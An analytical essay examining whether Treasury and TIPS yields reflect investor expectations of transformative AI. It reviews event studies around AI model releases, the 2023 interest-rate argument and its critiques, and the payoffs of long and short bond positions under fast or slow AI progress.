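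The July 2025 version also found, to the researchers' surprise, that yield moves around releases were of ordinary size (p-values above 0.3 in the main window), but more of them than usual were downward. If releases bring unusual amounts of news about the distant future, yields should move more than usual around them, sometimes up and sometimes down. Important news would be unlikely to produce this pattern unless nearly every release surprised investors in the same direction.

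The September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper reported a median fall in Treasury yields of more than ten basis points. Andrews and Farboodi argued that AI releases should not move yields at all if investors thought AI irrelevant to the wider economy. Many readers drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that investors did not believe in transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's post on the paper answered its title question with "No", and *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom*, a Risk.net article, described bond markets as unconvinced.

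The 2026 version dropped DeepSeek, covered a longer period and changed several dates. It moved xAI's Grok 1.5 from March to May 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.0 from December 2024 to January 2025. It also replaced OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, with the preview released that September. Yields still fell, which is reassuring, but the changes show how much judgment goes into choosing a release date. Estimates of how beliefs changed have been less stable. The estimated fall in the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome was 0.132 points per release in the July 2025 version, 0.208 in September 2025 and 0.098 in July 2026.

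### Open-weight models

The four labs in the 2026 sample keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the company. Other labs publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, modify and run it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added these open-weight models to the analysis and found that yields rose around their releases.

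His sample has 47 models released between November 2022 and August 2025. The 23 open ones come mainly from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, and the 24 closed ones are mostly those that Andrews and Farboodi studied. The table gives his estimates, in basis points, of the total change in thirty-year yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, with p-values in brackets.

| | Open-weight releases | Closed releases | Difference |
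|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries | +12.8 (0.06) | −17.6 (0.01) | 30.4 (<0.01) |
| TIPS | +6.8 (0.17) | −9.6 (0.05) | 16.4 (0.02) |

When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the effect was close to zero. This answers one puzzle about the 2025 results, which is how large a total effect they imply. Adding up those estimates, he calculates that AI releases in 2023 and 2024 would have left long Treasury yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, when the yields averaged only about 4.25%. If open models pushed yields up at the same time, the overall effect could be small.

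The fall in yields around closed releases is better supported than the rise around open ones. When Björkegren controlled for other news or used a shorter window, he often could not distinguish the rise from the ordinary trend, though the gap between open and closed releases usually stayed significant. Nearly half of that gap does not appear in TIPS yields, which suggests it reflects inflation expectations as much as real rates.

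Björkegren tried to explain the contrast by how good the models were, how close they were to the frontier, and whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later. None of these explained it consistently. Among open models, having a Chinese developer made no clear difference.

The Metaculus result seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi, who found forecasts very informative. The disagreement comes partly from the studies' different samples. For closed models alone, Björkegren's estimates also show larger falls in yields when forecasts moved earlier, but these estimates are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, they still found that the falls were concentrated where forecasts moved earlier, though the result was less statistically significant.

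Nobody knows why the type of licence should matter to bondholders. Björkegren suggests that because any firm can build on open models, they could lead more firms to borrow and invest, or that investors expect open models to bring more growth or more danger. He also says that something else may have moved yields on the release dates. Open and closed models use very similar technology, so if the difference in how yields respond is real, yields reflect more than how soon investors expect advanced AI to arrive.

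The effects of open and closed releases are also hard to separate, because some releases came within days of each other. OpenAI released an open model on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5, which is closed, two days later. Meta's open Llama 3.3 came out one day after OpenAI's o1. In those weeks, the regression splits the same daily yield changes between an open model, which supposedly raises yields, and a closed one, which supposedly lowers them. Simple medians show the same contrast, with yields falling by about ten basis points around closed releases and rising by about ten around open ones, so the regression did not create it. But the median rise around open releases mostly stays within the range that random dates produce.

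### Yields that fell before the release

Most of the fall happened before the public saw the models. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that yields start to drop 10 to 15 trading days before a release. In Björkegren's daily figures for closed models, the thirty-year Treasury yield had already fallen 12.2 basis points by the day before release. It fell about one more basis point on the day itself and another four over the following three weeks.

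Leaks could explain some of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release, and British and American government institutes tested o1 in advance. But few people had that access, and what they learned would have had to reach bond traders, in some cases weeks before the release. On Polymarket, a betting site, the odds on the week of GPT-5's release began to move only four days before it, although hints about the model's abilities had been circulating for months. An early fall would also appear if yields were dropping for unrelated reasons, or if companies tended to release models when markets were calm.

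Investors may also take time to understand a new model. Nvidia's shares fell sharply on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, and commentators blamed the model. Long windows around a release capture slow reactions as well as leaks, but they also capture more news unrelated to AI.

The thirty dates provide fewer than thirty independent observations, because the period fits only about 25 non-overlapping windows of 31 trading days, or 13 of the longer ones. If a long yield typically moves by six basis points a day, it would typically move by about 33 over 31 days, and the average of 25 separate windows would still be off by nearly 7 through chance alone. A fall of 10 to 18 basis points is between one and a half and three times that error, which is roughly consistent with the mixed p-values.

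The permutation test may also make the result look stronger than it is. Real releases come in clusters, while the random dates are usually more spread out. Much of the same random movement in yields affects all the dates in a cluster, so their average is less reliable. The time-shift test preserves the clusters, and its p-values are higher, though it also uses fewer releases. Björkegren checked his error estimates with random dates and found that his 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 91% to 92% of the time.

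His paper is the closest thing to an independent replication, but it predates the July 2026 version and uses many of the same releases. Models released since December 2025 would give a cleaner test, because the choice of labs, windows and statistical methods could not have been influenced by how yields moved around those releases.

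## Do today's yields show what investors expect of AI?

Andrews and Farboodi studied how yields move when AI companies release new models, while Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, writing in January 2023, studied the level of yields. The thirty-year US real yield was about 1.6% at the end of 2022. In their model, Ajeya Cotra's timeline for transformative AI adds 3.1 percentage points to that yield, and a 50% chance of arrival by 2032 adds 6.5. They saw no sign of such an increase and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or bond markets were badly wrong.

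The title of their post said that markets were not expecting such AI within thirty years, but in the text they claimed that markets decisively rejected only very short timelines, of ten years or so. Both claims are about what investors believe, and investors could be wrong about AI or have no view on it.

### Real yields since 2022

The 1.6% figure is fair, if slightly high for the month. The thirty-year real yield averaged 1.60% in November 2022 and 1.40% in December, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The monthly average rose to 2.48% in October 2023, fell below 2% that December, passed 2.6% in spring 2025 and was 2.73% in May 2026. *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, a post on Richter's financial blog (2026), reports that the yield reached 2.91% in July,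 the highest since the Treasury brought back thirty-year TIPS in 2010.

Ten-year yields also rose quickly, from a monthly average of 2.04% in May 2026 to 2.64% in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). On 19 November the Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at 2.903%, the highest yield at a ten-year auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) on the German financial site Aktiencheck. Twenty-year TIPS pay slightly less than thirty-year ones. The Federal Reserve listed them at 3.11% and 3.24% on one day in the second half of 2026.

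The table's November yields come from Aktiencheck's *US-Anleihen* (2026), which takes them from the data site Trading Economics. The last column gives the forward rate for years ten to thirty. It is approximate because the calculation assumes a single payment at maturity, while TIPS also pay coupons before then.

| | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield | Implied rate, years 10–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
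| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| May 2026 (average) | 2.04% | 2.73% | 3.1% |
| 23 November 2026 | 2.78% | 3.19% | 3.4% |

Between the end of 2022 and May 2026, rates for the later years rose much more than rates for the first ten. The pattern in the table could mean that investors had come to expect a transformation in the late 2030s, or that they wanted more compensation for holding long bonds. Since May, the ten-year yield has risen by 0.74 points and the implied rate for later years by only about 0.3 points.

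### Other reasons for the rise

Part of the rise is a recovery from an unusual low. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve bought a large share of the small TIPS market, and Richter thinks this pushed the thirty-year real yield down to −0.6% at the end of 2021. The yield rose sharply once the Fed wound down its purchases and began to shrink its holdings. In July 2026 the Fed still owned $380 billion of TIPS, or 17.6% of the total.

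Expected changes in the Fed's policy rate are probably the main cause of the rise in yields since May. By November the policy rate was 4%, and markets expected quarter-point increases in December and January and at least one more by the end of 2027, according to an earlier Aktiencheck report, also titled *US-Anleihen* (2026). Such increases affect interest rates over the next few years more than in the 2040s, so they raise ten-year yields more than thirty-year ones. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, had also stopped telling investors in advance where rates were heading. According to Richter's *Six Years into Bond Bear Market, 30-Year Treasury Yield Hits 5.28%* (2026), Warsh said in July that this had already pushed yields up because markets were now looking at economic data instead of the Fed.

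Richter also blames inflation. Its direct effect seems small, judging by figures in Mint's *Inflation isn't causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026). The ordinary ten-year Treasury yield rose by 0.83 percentage points between 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, and September. Real yields account for 0.76 points of that, while markets' expected ten-year inflation rose only from 2.26% to 2.34%. Inflation can still raise real yields indirectly if investors expect the Fed to raise rates to fight it.

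TIPS yields may also slightly overstate the real rate. At the November auction, the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields implied inflation of 2.15% a year, although prices had risen 3.8% over the previous year by one official measure. David Enna of Tipswatch called 2.15% highly unlikely as a forecast and attributed it to a turbulent week. TIPS are harder to sell than ordinary Treasuries, so in such weeks buyers may want a higher yield for reasons unrelated to growth, inflation or AI.

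Mint attributes the rise in yields mostly to government borrowing. The US government owes $40 trillion and sells over $230 billion of ten-, twenty- and thirty-year bonds each quarter. Private investors owned roughly half of Treasuries a decade ago and now own about 75%, and they care more about price than central banks do. Mint says the term premium reflects these pressures. But the premium was 0.73 percentage points at the end of August, after a brief peak of 0.90, and Ramaswamy and colleagues cite estimates of about 0.7 for the spring. If these estimates are comparable, the term premium explains little of the summer's rise in real yields, and higher expected short-term rates explain more.

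Borrowing to pay for AI also pushes up yields, but this is little evidence of whether investors expect transformative AI. Companies issued nearly $1.7 trillion of debt in the first eight months of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier, partly to pay for AI. They compete with the government for lenders, which raises yields. This would happen even if investors expected AI to be only an ordinary new industry, or if the data centres turned out to be a waste of money.

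Mint's *Inflation protection is on sale* lists AI's effect on productivity as another possible reason for high thirty-year yields. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) agrees that rates might have to rise if AI makes new investments more profitable, even if it also lowers inflation. But he finds little sign of faster productivity growth so far. In the second quarter of 2026, American workers produced about 2% more per hour than a year earlier, which is only slightly faster than the trend from 2004 to 2019. So any effect of AI on yields through productivity still depends on what investors expect.

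### How much AI could yields reflect?

Even if AI were the only thing moving yields, a small chance of it would be hard to see in a thirty-year yield. The ceiling on yields from the earlier arrival example also works in reverse. If AI has raised the yield on a bond with $h$ years left by $\Delta y$, investors must think its chance of arriving within those years is at least

$$p \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-h\,\Delta y}.$$

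A one-point rise in the thirty-year yield that nothing else explains would therefore imply at least a 26% chance of AI within thirty years. (If the price had already fully reflected a 20% chance, the new figure would be at least 41%.)

A 10% chance adds at most 0.35 points. The thirty-year real yield rose by 0.51 points between August and October 2023, then fell back completely by December. The effect would be impossible to distinguish from swings that large.

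Inferring the chance of AI from the level of yields also requires knowing what yields would be without AI. The table applies the bound to several guesses at that no-AI level.

| Thirty-year real yield without AI | Minimum chance of AI if the yield is 1.6% (end of 2022) | Minimum chance if it is 3.2% (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4% (average for December 2021) | 45% | 66% |
| 1.1% (average for 2010–2019) | 14% | 47% |
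| 1.6% | 0% | 38% |
| 2.8% (Chow and colleagues' model without AI) | 0% | 11% |

The 66% isn't credible, because yields in 2021 were low for reasons that have since disappeared. But choosing between 1.1% and 2.8% is a real problem, because someone who thinks the 2010s were normal would draw a very different conclusion from the same yield than someone who thinks the Fed held yields down throughout that decade. The argument that yields were too low in 2022 for investors to expect AI has the same weakness. It works best against timelines so short that their effect would be clear under any reasonable baseline.

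The ten-year yield is a better test of those short timelines, because the bond's loss is spread over fewer years. If investors at the end of 2022 had seen a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, the ten-year yield should have been 6.9 points higher than without that risk. The actual yield was 1.6%, so the yield without that risk would have been about −5%. This makes Chow and colleagues' narrower claim fairly convincing if investors expected AI to make bonds worthless. But a 10% chance would have added only about one point, and the data cannot rule that out.

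The calculation also gives only a minimum for the chance investors assign to transformative AI. If they expect AI to make bondholders poorer, as in the models of Maresca and Chen, yields could stay low however likely they think it is. Once other causes are accounted for, a high yield can show that investors see at least some chance of transformative AI, but a low yield doesn't show that they see little chance unless they also expect AI to bring shared wealth or extinction.

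### Would anyone correct a wrong price?

Chow and colleagues trust bond prices because investors who misjudge them can lose a lot of money. Someone who knew that real rates were about to triple could make a fortune betting against long bonds, and such bets would push prices towards the right level. In the forum discussion, they stressed that this correction does not require most investors to agree, because the best-informed have the strongest reason to trade. They also said that easy profits are rare in a market as large as the government debt market.

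A reply on the forum accepted their assumptions about AI but argued that nobody would make the bet. Suppose a contract pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. Its owner will then be dead or so rich that $100 makes no difference, so nobody would buy it on the last day. An investor who understood this would not buy it the day before either, because they could not resell it, and so on back to the present. Even an investor who was right about AI would gain nothing useful from the bet, and would have tied up money while it still mattered.

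Unlike this contract, a bet on bonds can pay off before AI arrives, as soon as other people start to expect it. The reply conceded this but said the bet then depends on when ordinary savers notice, which might be too late for anyone to enjoy the profit.

That is a good objection if AI arrives with almost no warning. But if investors change their minds several years before it arrives, a fund manager could make the trade, collect the profit and spend it. The backward reasoning also depends on everyone being sure that money will become useless. Several commenters who expected AI soon still wanted to own assets afterwards, because property rights might survive or because they hoped to give the money away.

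But if investors expect money to be more useful after AI arrives, they have less reason to mark down long bonds, at least if a bond's fixed payment will also be useful to them. So this answer to the objection also weakens the original argument that AI should raise yields.

Chow and colleagues pointed out that investors who expect AI soon could borrow cheaply and spend the money now, for example on AI safety work, without waiting for the market to agree with them. But according to the forum reply, no individual can spend enough to move interest rates. By its estimates, the world's assets are worth $500 trillion or more, and tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save before rates moved.

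One commenter calculated how strong the incentive to spend sooner would be for someone who has $5 million to spend over fifty years and learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. With interest rates at zero, the best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for the first five years and $91,000 a year after that, instead of $100,000 throughout. In the commenter's model, switching to this plan is worth about as much as a 3% increase in spending every year.

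That is a large change in behaviour for a small benefit. If most savers made this change, real rates would have to rise a lot. But many people would not bother for a 3% benefit, especially if they had to pay interest to bring their spending forward. So an investor could believe the forecast and do little about it. Professional traders have a stronger incentive, because they can take positions much larger than their own savings.

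Other commenters thought the investors who held such views had too little money to affect interest rates. One argued that even if investors with $1 trillion expected AI soon, they would buy shares in chipmakers and AI companies, where they could expect higher returns than from a bet on interest rates. They could afford only a small part of those industries, and other investors would happily sell to them as prices rose. Another asked how bond prices could reflect an imminent AI transformation if most bankers, billionaires and hedge fund managers rejected the idea, since they would trade against anyone who tried to move the price.

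The authors replied that this argument would imply that prices never respond to new information. They said prices can change without much trading because investors adjust what they are willing to pay when they learn something. The first commenter agreed that this could happen if nobody wanted to take the other side of the trade, but expected that plenty of investors would.

Each is right about a different kind of information. If a respected fund bets heavily that a company's accounts are false, other investors may suspect that the fund knows something and sell before checking. They are less likely to follow a bet based on a public argument about AI that most of them have already dismissed. In that case the price can stay wrong as long as the people who are right remain a small minority.

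On LessWrong, a related discussion site, one commenter doubted that traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind. He thought an internal search of trading firms' messages would find nobody connecting AI timelines to interest rates. Another replied that he was rejecting the efficient market hypothesis, which the post had assumed. That reply defends the post's logic but gives no reason to believe the assumption. Commenters also recalled that share prices reacted late to the pandemic in early 2020, even though a pandemic was a familiar danger.

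Some interest-rate contracts seem to get very little attention. One commenter spent nearly two months trying to sell a futures contract on short-term rates in December 2032, repeatedly lowering his price, and concluded that nobody was watching it. He had more success with 2029 contracts. One trader's experience is weak evidence, and the market for thirty-year Treasuries is much busier.

Bond investors may be paying more attention to AI than they were in 2023. Yields have moved around the time of AI model releases, although the evidence is mixed and the average move was opposite to what Chow and colleagues predicted. If the people most convinced about AI put their money into shares and data centres, their expectations should be easier to see there.

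### Company spending and expert forecasts

Wachter and Wachter fitted a model to technology companies' AI spending. In it, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had about $620 billion of relevant capital in 2022 and were on course to invest about $2.45 trillion between 2024 and 2027. For that investment to break even, productivity in the AI sector must have risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

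The model then allows for another jump of the same size in 2029 and one more in 2030, each with a 50% chance. Once the economy has adjusted, AI has raised GDP by about 5% if neither jump happens, 20% if one does, and 58% if both do.

In the model, each year after 2030 has a 4% chance of a further jump. This figure comes from share prices. The S&P 500 pays annual dividends of about 1.06% of its price, so if investors want a real return of about 8%, dividends have to grow by roughly 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of a jump gives that growth on average.

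The resulting interest rates depend heavily on how much people dislike risk. Wachter and Wachter separate this from people's willingness to move spending between years, while the simpler formula uses a single $\gamma$ for both. The table gives their safe real rates after 2030.

| Risk aversion | No AI boom | No extra jumps by 2030 | Two extra jumps by 2030 | AI sector is the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
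| 1 | 3.90% | 4.11% | 4.81% | 5.85% |
| 3 | 3.63% | 3.81% | 4.18% | 4.16% |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.26% | 3.36% | 3.18% |

The half-point rise mentioned earlier is for the most extreme cases with a risk aversion of 3. With a risk aversion of 6, the rate hardly changes even when AI makes up the entire economy, because precautionary saving cancels most of the effect of faster growth. Instead, shares have to offer a much higher return than bonds. With a risk aversion of 3, the gap between their returns widens by about three percentage points when AI makes up the entire economy.

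Treasury yields might rise by even less than the safe rate. Wachter and Wachter estimate that faster growth could offset 20 to 40 basis points of the increase by making the US government a safer borrower. Companies could therefore be right to spend trillions on AI while bond yields barely respond. This seriously weakens the case that low yields show investors expect little from AI.

But the model's growth estimate depends partly on bond yields, so it is not an independent check on what those yields mean. The 8% return it assumes investors want includes the thirty-year TIPS yield, then 2.7%, and an assumed 5% premium for holding shares. A lower TIPS yield would have given a lower estimate of growth. Dividends per share can also grow because companies buy back shares, so some of the 7% might come from a falling number of shares.

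Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the companies could also be overinvesting, each hoping to win a market that can't support all five. In their most extreme scenario, which has two extra jumps, AI adds an average of 8.3% a year to GDP between 2024 and 2030, far below the 30% growth in Chow and colleagues' version of transformative AI.

Expert forecasts measure beliefs more directly, though the forecasters don't lose money on bonds if they are wrong. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about the American economy. Halperin, who co-wrote the 2023 argument, also worked on this project. In all five groups, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5%. Ordinary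 forecasts put growth at 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run.

With $\gamma = 1$ and no uncertainty, the extra growth would raise real rates by 0.5 to 0.8 points. With $\gamma = 0.53$, the average of Chow and colleagues' estimates based on changes in growth forecasts, the increase would be 0.3 to 0.4 points. Either amount could easily be part of the rise in yields since 2022, but the other causes of that rise are large enough to make it hard to distinguish.

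Karger and colleagues also asked experts to assume rapid progress, with AI outperforming people at many mental and physical tasks. The experts still expected growth of only around 4% a year, which would raise real rates by about two percentage points with $\gamma = 1$, or a little over one with $\gamma = 0.53$. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half the decline, or roughly 10 million lost jobs. If savers feared losing their own jobs, they might save more, and yields would rise by less.

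The experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. If bond investors are similar, yields could change because investors have revised their view of AI's economic effects, even if their timelines are the same. Someone who bought long bonds because they expected slow AI progress could then lose money even if progress was slow, because investors had come to expect more growth from fairly modest AI.

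## What do long and short bond positions pay under fast and slow AI?

In the earlier example, transformative AI may arrive in year ten and bring growth of 30% a year. If investors see a 20% chance of this happening, a bond that pays 100 in thirty years costs 32.6. If that chance fell to zero tomorrow, the price would rise to 40.7, a gain of 25% for the owner. If arrival became certain, the price would drop to about 0.15, and the owner would lose over 99%, which would be a short seller's gain.

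| Chance of AI in today's price | Owner's gain if the chance vanishes | Owner's loss if arrival becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 25% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 99% | 99.3% |

The bond is nearly worthless in the AI case, so its price is about $(1-p)D_0$, where $p$ is the chance of AI and $D_0$ is the price without AI. When the chance vanishes, the owner gains

$$\frac{D_0}{(1-p)D_0} - 1 = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

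This is a fair bet because, at 20%, the owner has an 80% chance of winning 25 and a 20% chance of losing 100, which averages to zero. An investor has to disagree with the market to expect a profit. If the investor's own probability is $q$, the owner's expected gain is about $(p-q)/(1-p)$, and the short seller's is the negative of that.

Suppose a long bond's price reflects a 2% chance that AI will arrive and make the bond worthless. Someone certain that AI will never arrive can gain only about 2% by owning the bond, while someone who puts the chance at 50% can expect to gain 49% of its price by shorting it. If bond investors have ignored AI, as many critics of the interest-rate argument believe, long bonds are almost useless as a bet on slow AI.

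The owner may also have to wait for the gain. If investors never change their minds and AI fails to arrive, the owner earns the 25% gradually over thirty years, through a yield of 3.7% instead of 3.0%.

Most long bonds pay coupons, which reduce both the possible gain and the possible loss. In this model, a thirty-year bond with a coupon of about 3% costs 100 with no chance of AI and 86 with a 20% chance. Someone who buys at 86 gains 16% if the chance falls to zero and loses 63% if AI's arrival becomes certain. The first ten years of coupons keep their value, which limits the loss.

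### Ways to take each side

The simplest way to bet on slow AI is to buy TIPS or ordinary Treasuries outright, and the simplest way to bet on fast AI is to own fewer of them than usual. Owning fewer costs little but also earns little, so an investor who wants a larger bet on fast AI has to owe fixed payments to someone else.

| Position | Running cost or income | Calls for cash | Effect of inflation |
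|---|---|---|---|
| Own TIPS | Earns the real yield plus inflation | None | Payments keep pace |
| Own ordinary Treasuries | Earns a fixed yield | None | Loses if it exceeds expectations |
| Short TIPS, or a fund that holds them | Owes the real yield, inflation and a borrowing fee; may earn interest on the sale proceeds | Broker can demand more collateral | Raises the debt |
| Sell Treasury futures | Loses roughly the bond yield minus the short-term rate | Daily | Gains if expectations rise |
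| Pay the fixed side of an interest-rate swap | Pays the fixed rate, receives the short-term rate | Usually daily | Gains if expectations rise |
| Own an inverse fund | As for futures, plus fees | None | Gains if expectations rise |
| Borrow at a fixed rate | Pays the loan rate, earns whatever the money earns | None beyond the agreed payments | Shrinks the debt |

A futures contract sets a price now for a bond to be delivered later. The seller doesn't have to borrow the bond, but must replace the contract every few months to maintain the position. In a swap, one side pays a fixed rate for a period such as thirty years and receives the short-term rate as it changes. If short-term rates rise to 10%, someone who pays a fixed 5% collects the difference.

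Figures for 19 November 2026 in Aktiencheck's *US-Anleihen* give a rough idea of what a short position costs. The thirty-year Treasury yielded 5.44% and three-month bills 4.26%, so a short seller who earned the bill rate on the proceeds would lose about 1.2% of the bond's value a year if yields didn't change. Shorting thirty-year TIPS, which yielded 3.19% on top of inflation, would cost about 2.6% a year if inflation stayed at 3.7%, but about 1% if it fell to 2.1%.

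The thirty-year TIPS first sold in February 2026 shows how inflation reduces a short seller's profit. Its quoted price fell from about 98 to 88.3 by August. Tipswatch gives an inflation index of 1.03055 for the bond at the end of that month, so buying it back cost about 91, and the short seller also owed a coupon of about 1.2. The quoted price had fallen by 10%, but the short seller's profit was only about 6% before interest and fees. TIPS are also harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries. Richter puts the whole TIPS market at $2.16 trillion, or 6.8% of the government's marketable debt.

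Shorting ordinary Treasuries is easier, but a fall in expected inflation can offset the gain from higher real yields. If AI raised real yields by one point and lowered expected inflation by one point, nominal yields would not move and the short seller would earn nothing. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) confirms that this was not a problem in 2026, when real yields accounted for most of the rise in nominal yields.

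Chow and colleagues suggest shorting LTPZ, a fund of long-term TIPS with a duration of about 20, or buying a fund that bets against ordinary Treasuries with maturities of twenty years or more. TBF offers the second bet without leverage, TBT with double leverage and TTT with triple. They estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in yields would cut LTPZ's value by 60% and earn TTT's owner 162%. The 60% figure ignores convexity, which would reduce the loss to nearer 45%.

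The second figure depends heavily on the path yields take, because these funds reset their bets daily. Suppose bonds rise 1% one day, return to their old price the next, and repeat this for a year. The triple fund loses 3% and then gains 2.97% of what remains, so it falls 0.12% every two days. After 250 trading days, the bonds are unchanged and the fund has lost about 14%. A smooth rise in yields would help the fund, since it would keep enlarging a winning bet. These funds seem poorly suited to an investor who expects to wait years for the market to price in AI.

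Taking out a long-term fixed-rate loan is a way to short bonds without a broker. Someone who borrows for thirty years at 6% and can later lend at 12% profits in the same way as a short seller. Most people pay higher interest than the US government, so rates have to rise further for them to profit than for someone shorting Treasuries. But many American mortgages let the borrower refinance if rates fall, which limits the loss if AI progress is slow.

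### Getting paid in time

A short seller profits when other investors come to expect faster AI progress, but this has to happen while the seller can still use the money. If bond markets react in 2035 and money loses its use in 2036, the seller has a year to collect and spend the profit. If markets react only after everyone is dead, or so rich that the profit makes no difference, the seller has paid the cost of holding the position for nothing.

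A simple calculation shows how much warning the bet needs. Let $w$ be the share of AI futures in which markets react in time. In those futures the short seller gains nearly the whole value of the bond. In the other AI futures, assume that neither profit nor loss matters. Without AI, the seller loses $p/(1-p)$. The bet is then worth making on average if

$$w > \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

If the market-implied probability of fast AI is 20% and the short seller's estimate is 50%, markets must react in time in at least 25% of fast-AI scenarios for the seller to break even. If the seller's estimate is 30%, the requirement rises to 58%. These figures leave out running costs and assume that a dollar is equally useful whether or not fast AI arrives, so the true threshold could be well above or below them.

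Short sellers also pay to wait for yields to rise. At current rates, a one-point rise in the thirty-year yield would lower the price of an ordinary thirty-year Treasury by about 13%, which would be the seller's gain. A running cost of 1.2% a year would use up that gain in eleven years. The bond's remaining maturity also shrinks, so the seller has to keep replacing it with a longer one to stay exposed to rates in the distant future.

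A short seller of long bonds could lose money even if they are right about fast AI progress, because AI may lower yields before it raises them. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* argues that AI could be good for bonds over the medium term, through precautionary saving and hopes for better public finances, even if it raises growth later. Andrews and Farboodi's finding that yields tended to fall around AI releases fits this sequence.

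Sellers who use borrowed money may be forced to close their positions during that stage. The newest thirty-year Treasury rose 2.8% in six trading days, from about 98.5 on 13 November 2026 (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week*, 2026) to 101.2 (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). A futures seller who had put down 5% of the contract's value as margin would have lost more than half of that margin and would have needed to add cash or close the position.

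Chow and colleagues acknowledge that investors could be forced to close their positions before the market corrects. Their other suggestion, borrowing at a fixed rate to spend now, doesn't depend on a correction. But if AI is slow, the borrower still has to repay the debt from whatever income is left.

### Extinction, abundance, default and a bust

If extinction comes without warning, all these positions are worthless. If investors fear it for some years beforehand, TIPS and ordinary Treasuries both lose most of their value and short positions pay well. A long-bond owner who wants to spend more in those last years would have to sell at the low price.

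If AI makes everyone twenty times richer, the government can easily pay its bondholders, but the payments matter little to them. Short sellers profit as soon as yields rise, and probably have little need for the money later. If AI made most goods cheaper, the fixed dollars from an ordinary Treasury would buy more, while the payments on TIPS would shrink, though the principal due at maturity can't fall below its original value. Either bond could be extremely valuable to a holder who lost a job to AI and didn't share in the boom.

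A US default would hurt the owners of both kinds of bond and help short sellers, who could buy the bonds back cheaply. The fixed-rate payer in a swap would gain only if interest rates rose, because the swap's payments don't depend on whether the government pays its debts. High inflation would cause owners of ordinary Treasuries much of the loss they would suffer in a default, even if the government never missed a payment. TIPS protect against this only if the government measures inflation honestly, and several commenters on Tipswatch's report of the August auction doubted that it always would.

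An AI investment bust is probably the best of these outcomes for owners of long bonds. The closest precedent is the collapse of the dotcom bubble. Ten-year Treasury yields fell from around 6.5% at the first two auctions of 2000 to around 5.8% at the last two, as the bubble burst and the economy headed for recession (Richter 2026, *Thoughts on the 10-Year Treasury Auction’s 5.30% Yield, Highest since 2000*). A fall of that size raises a ten-year bond's price by about 5%, and a thirty-year bond's by more if its yield falls as far.

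Something similar happened on a small scale in November 2026, when ten-year yields fell from about 5.14% to 4.9% while shares and corporate debt were under pressure. Aktiencheck's *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026) attributes the fall to investors looking for safety. By 2 December the yield was back up to about 5.06%, according to the same site's *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026).

Technology companies would also borrow less after a bust, which should lower yields further. But the US government would lose the extra tax revenue that Lustig, Kung and Paron think bond investors are counting on, and yields could rise if investors worried about its debts. AI could also keep advancing after a bust, as the internet continued to spread after 2000, so bond owners could profit from falling AI shares even if the technology arrived on schedule.

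### The losses of 2022

Someone who bought a thirty-year zero-coupon real bond at the end of 2021 as a bet on slow AI would have lost 41% after inflation over the next year. The thirty-year real yield averaged −0.42% in December 2021 and 1.40% in December 2022, according to the St. Louis Fed. At those yields, the price of a bond that pays 100 in today's purchasing power would have fallen from 113.5 to 66.8.

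In the earlier model, a rise in the perceived chance of AI from zero to about 41% would have caused the same loss. But AI was almost certainly not the cause. The yield had reached 1.71% in October, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November, and it fell in December. Even Chow and colleagues, who had good reason to look for signs of AI in bond prices, attribute the rise to other causes, such as tighter monetary policy.

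Owners of ordinary long Treasuries also did badly. Richter's example is a thirty-year bond that the Treasury sold in August 2020 at a yield of 1.406%. By July 2026 it traded at around 48 cents on the dollar. Silicon Valley Bank and several other American banks had bought long bonds when the Federal Reserve was signalling that rates would stay near zero, and they failed in 2023 after the bonds lost value.

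The 41% loss was much larger than the 25% that bondholders could have gained from slow AI, even if the price had fully reflected a 20% chance of fast AI. An investor in long bonds can be right that AI progress will be slow and still lose more from an ordinary change in monetary policy than they could have gained from being right.

### A short position from January 2023

The best test so far of the short position starts on 10 January 2023, when Chow and colleagues published their forum post. The thirty-year real yield averaged 1.42% that month. At that yield, a reader could have sold short a thirty-year zero-coupon real bond for 65.5 per 100 of principal. By 23 November 2026, the bond had about 26 years left and the thirty-year yield was 3.19%, according to Aktiencheck's *US-Anleihen*. That yield would put the bond's price at about 44 in January 2023 purchasing power. The reader would have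 gained 33% after inflation, before carry.

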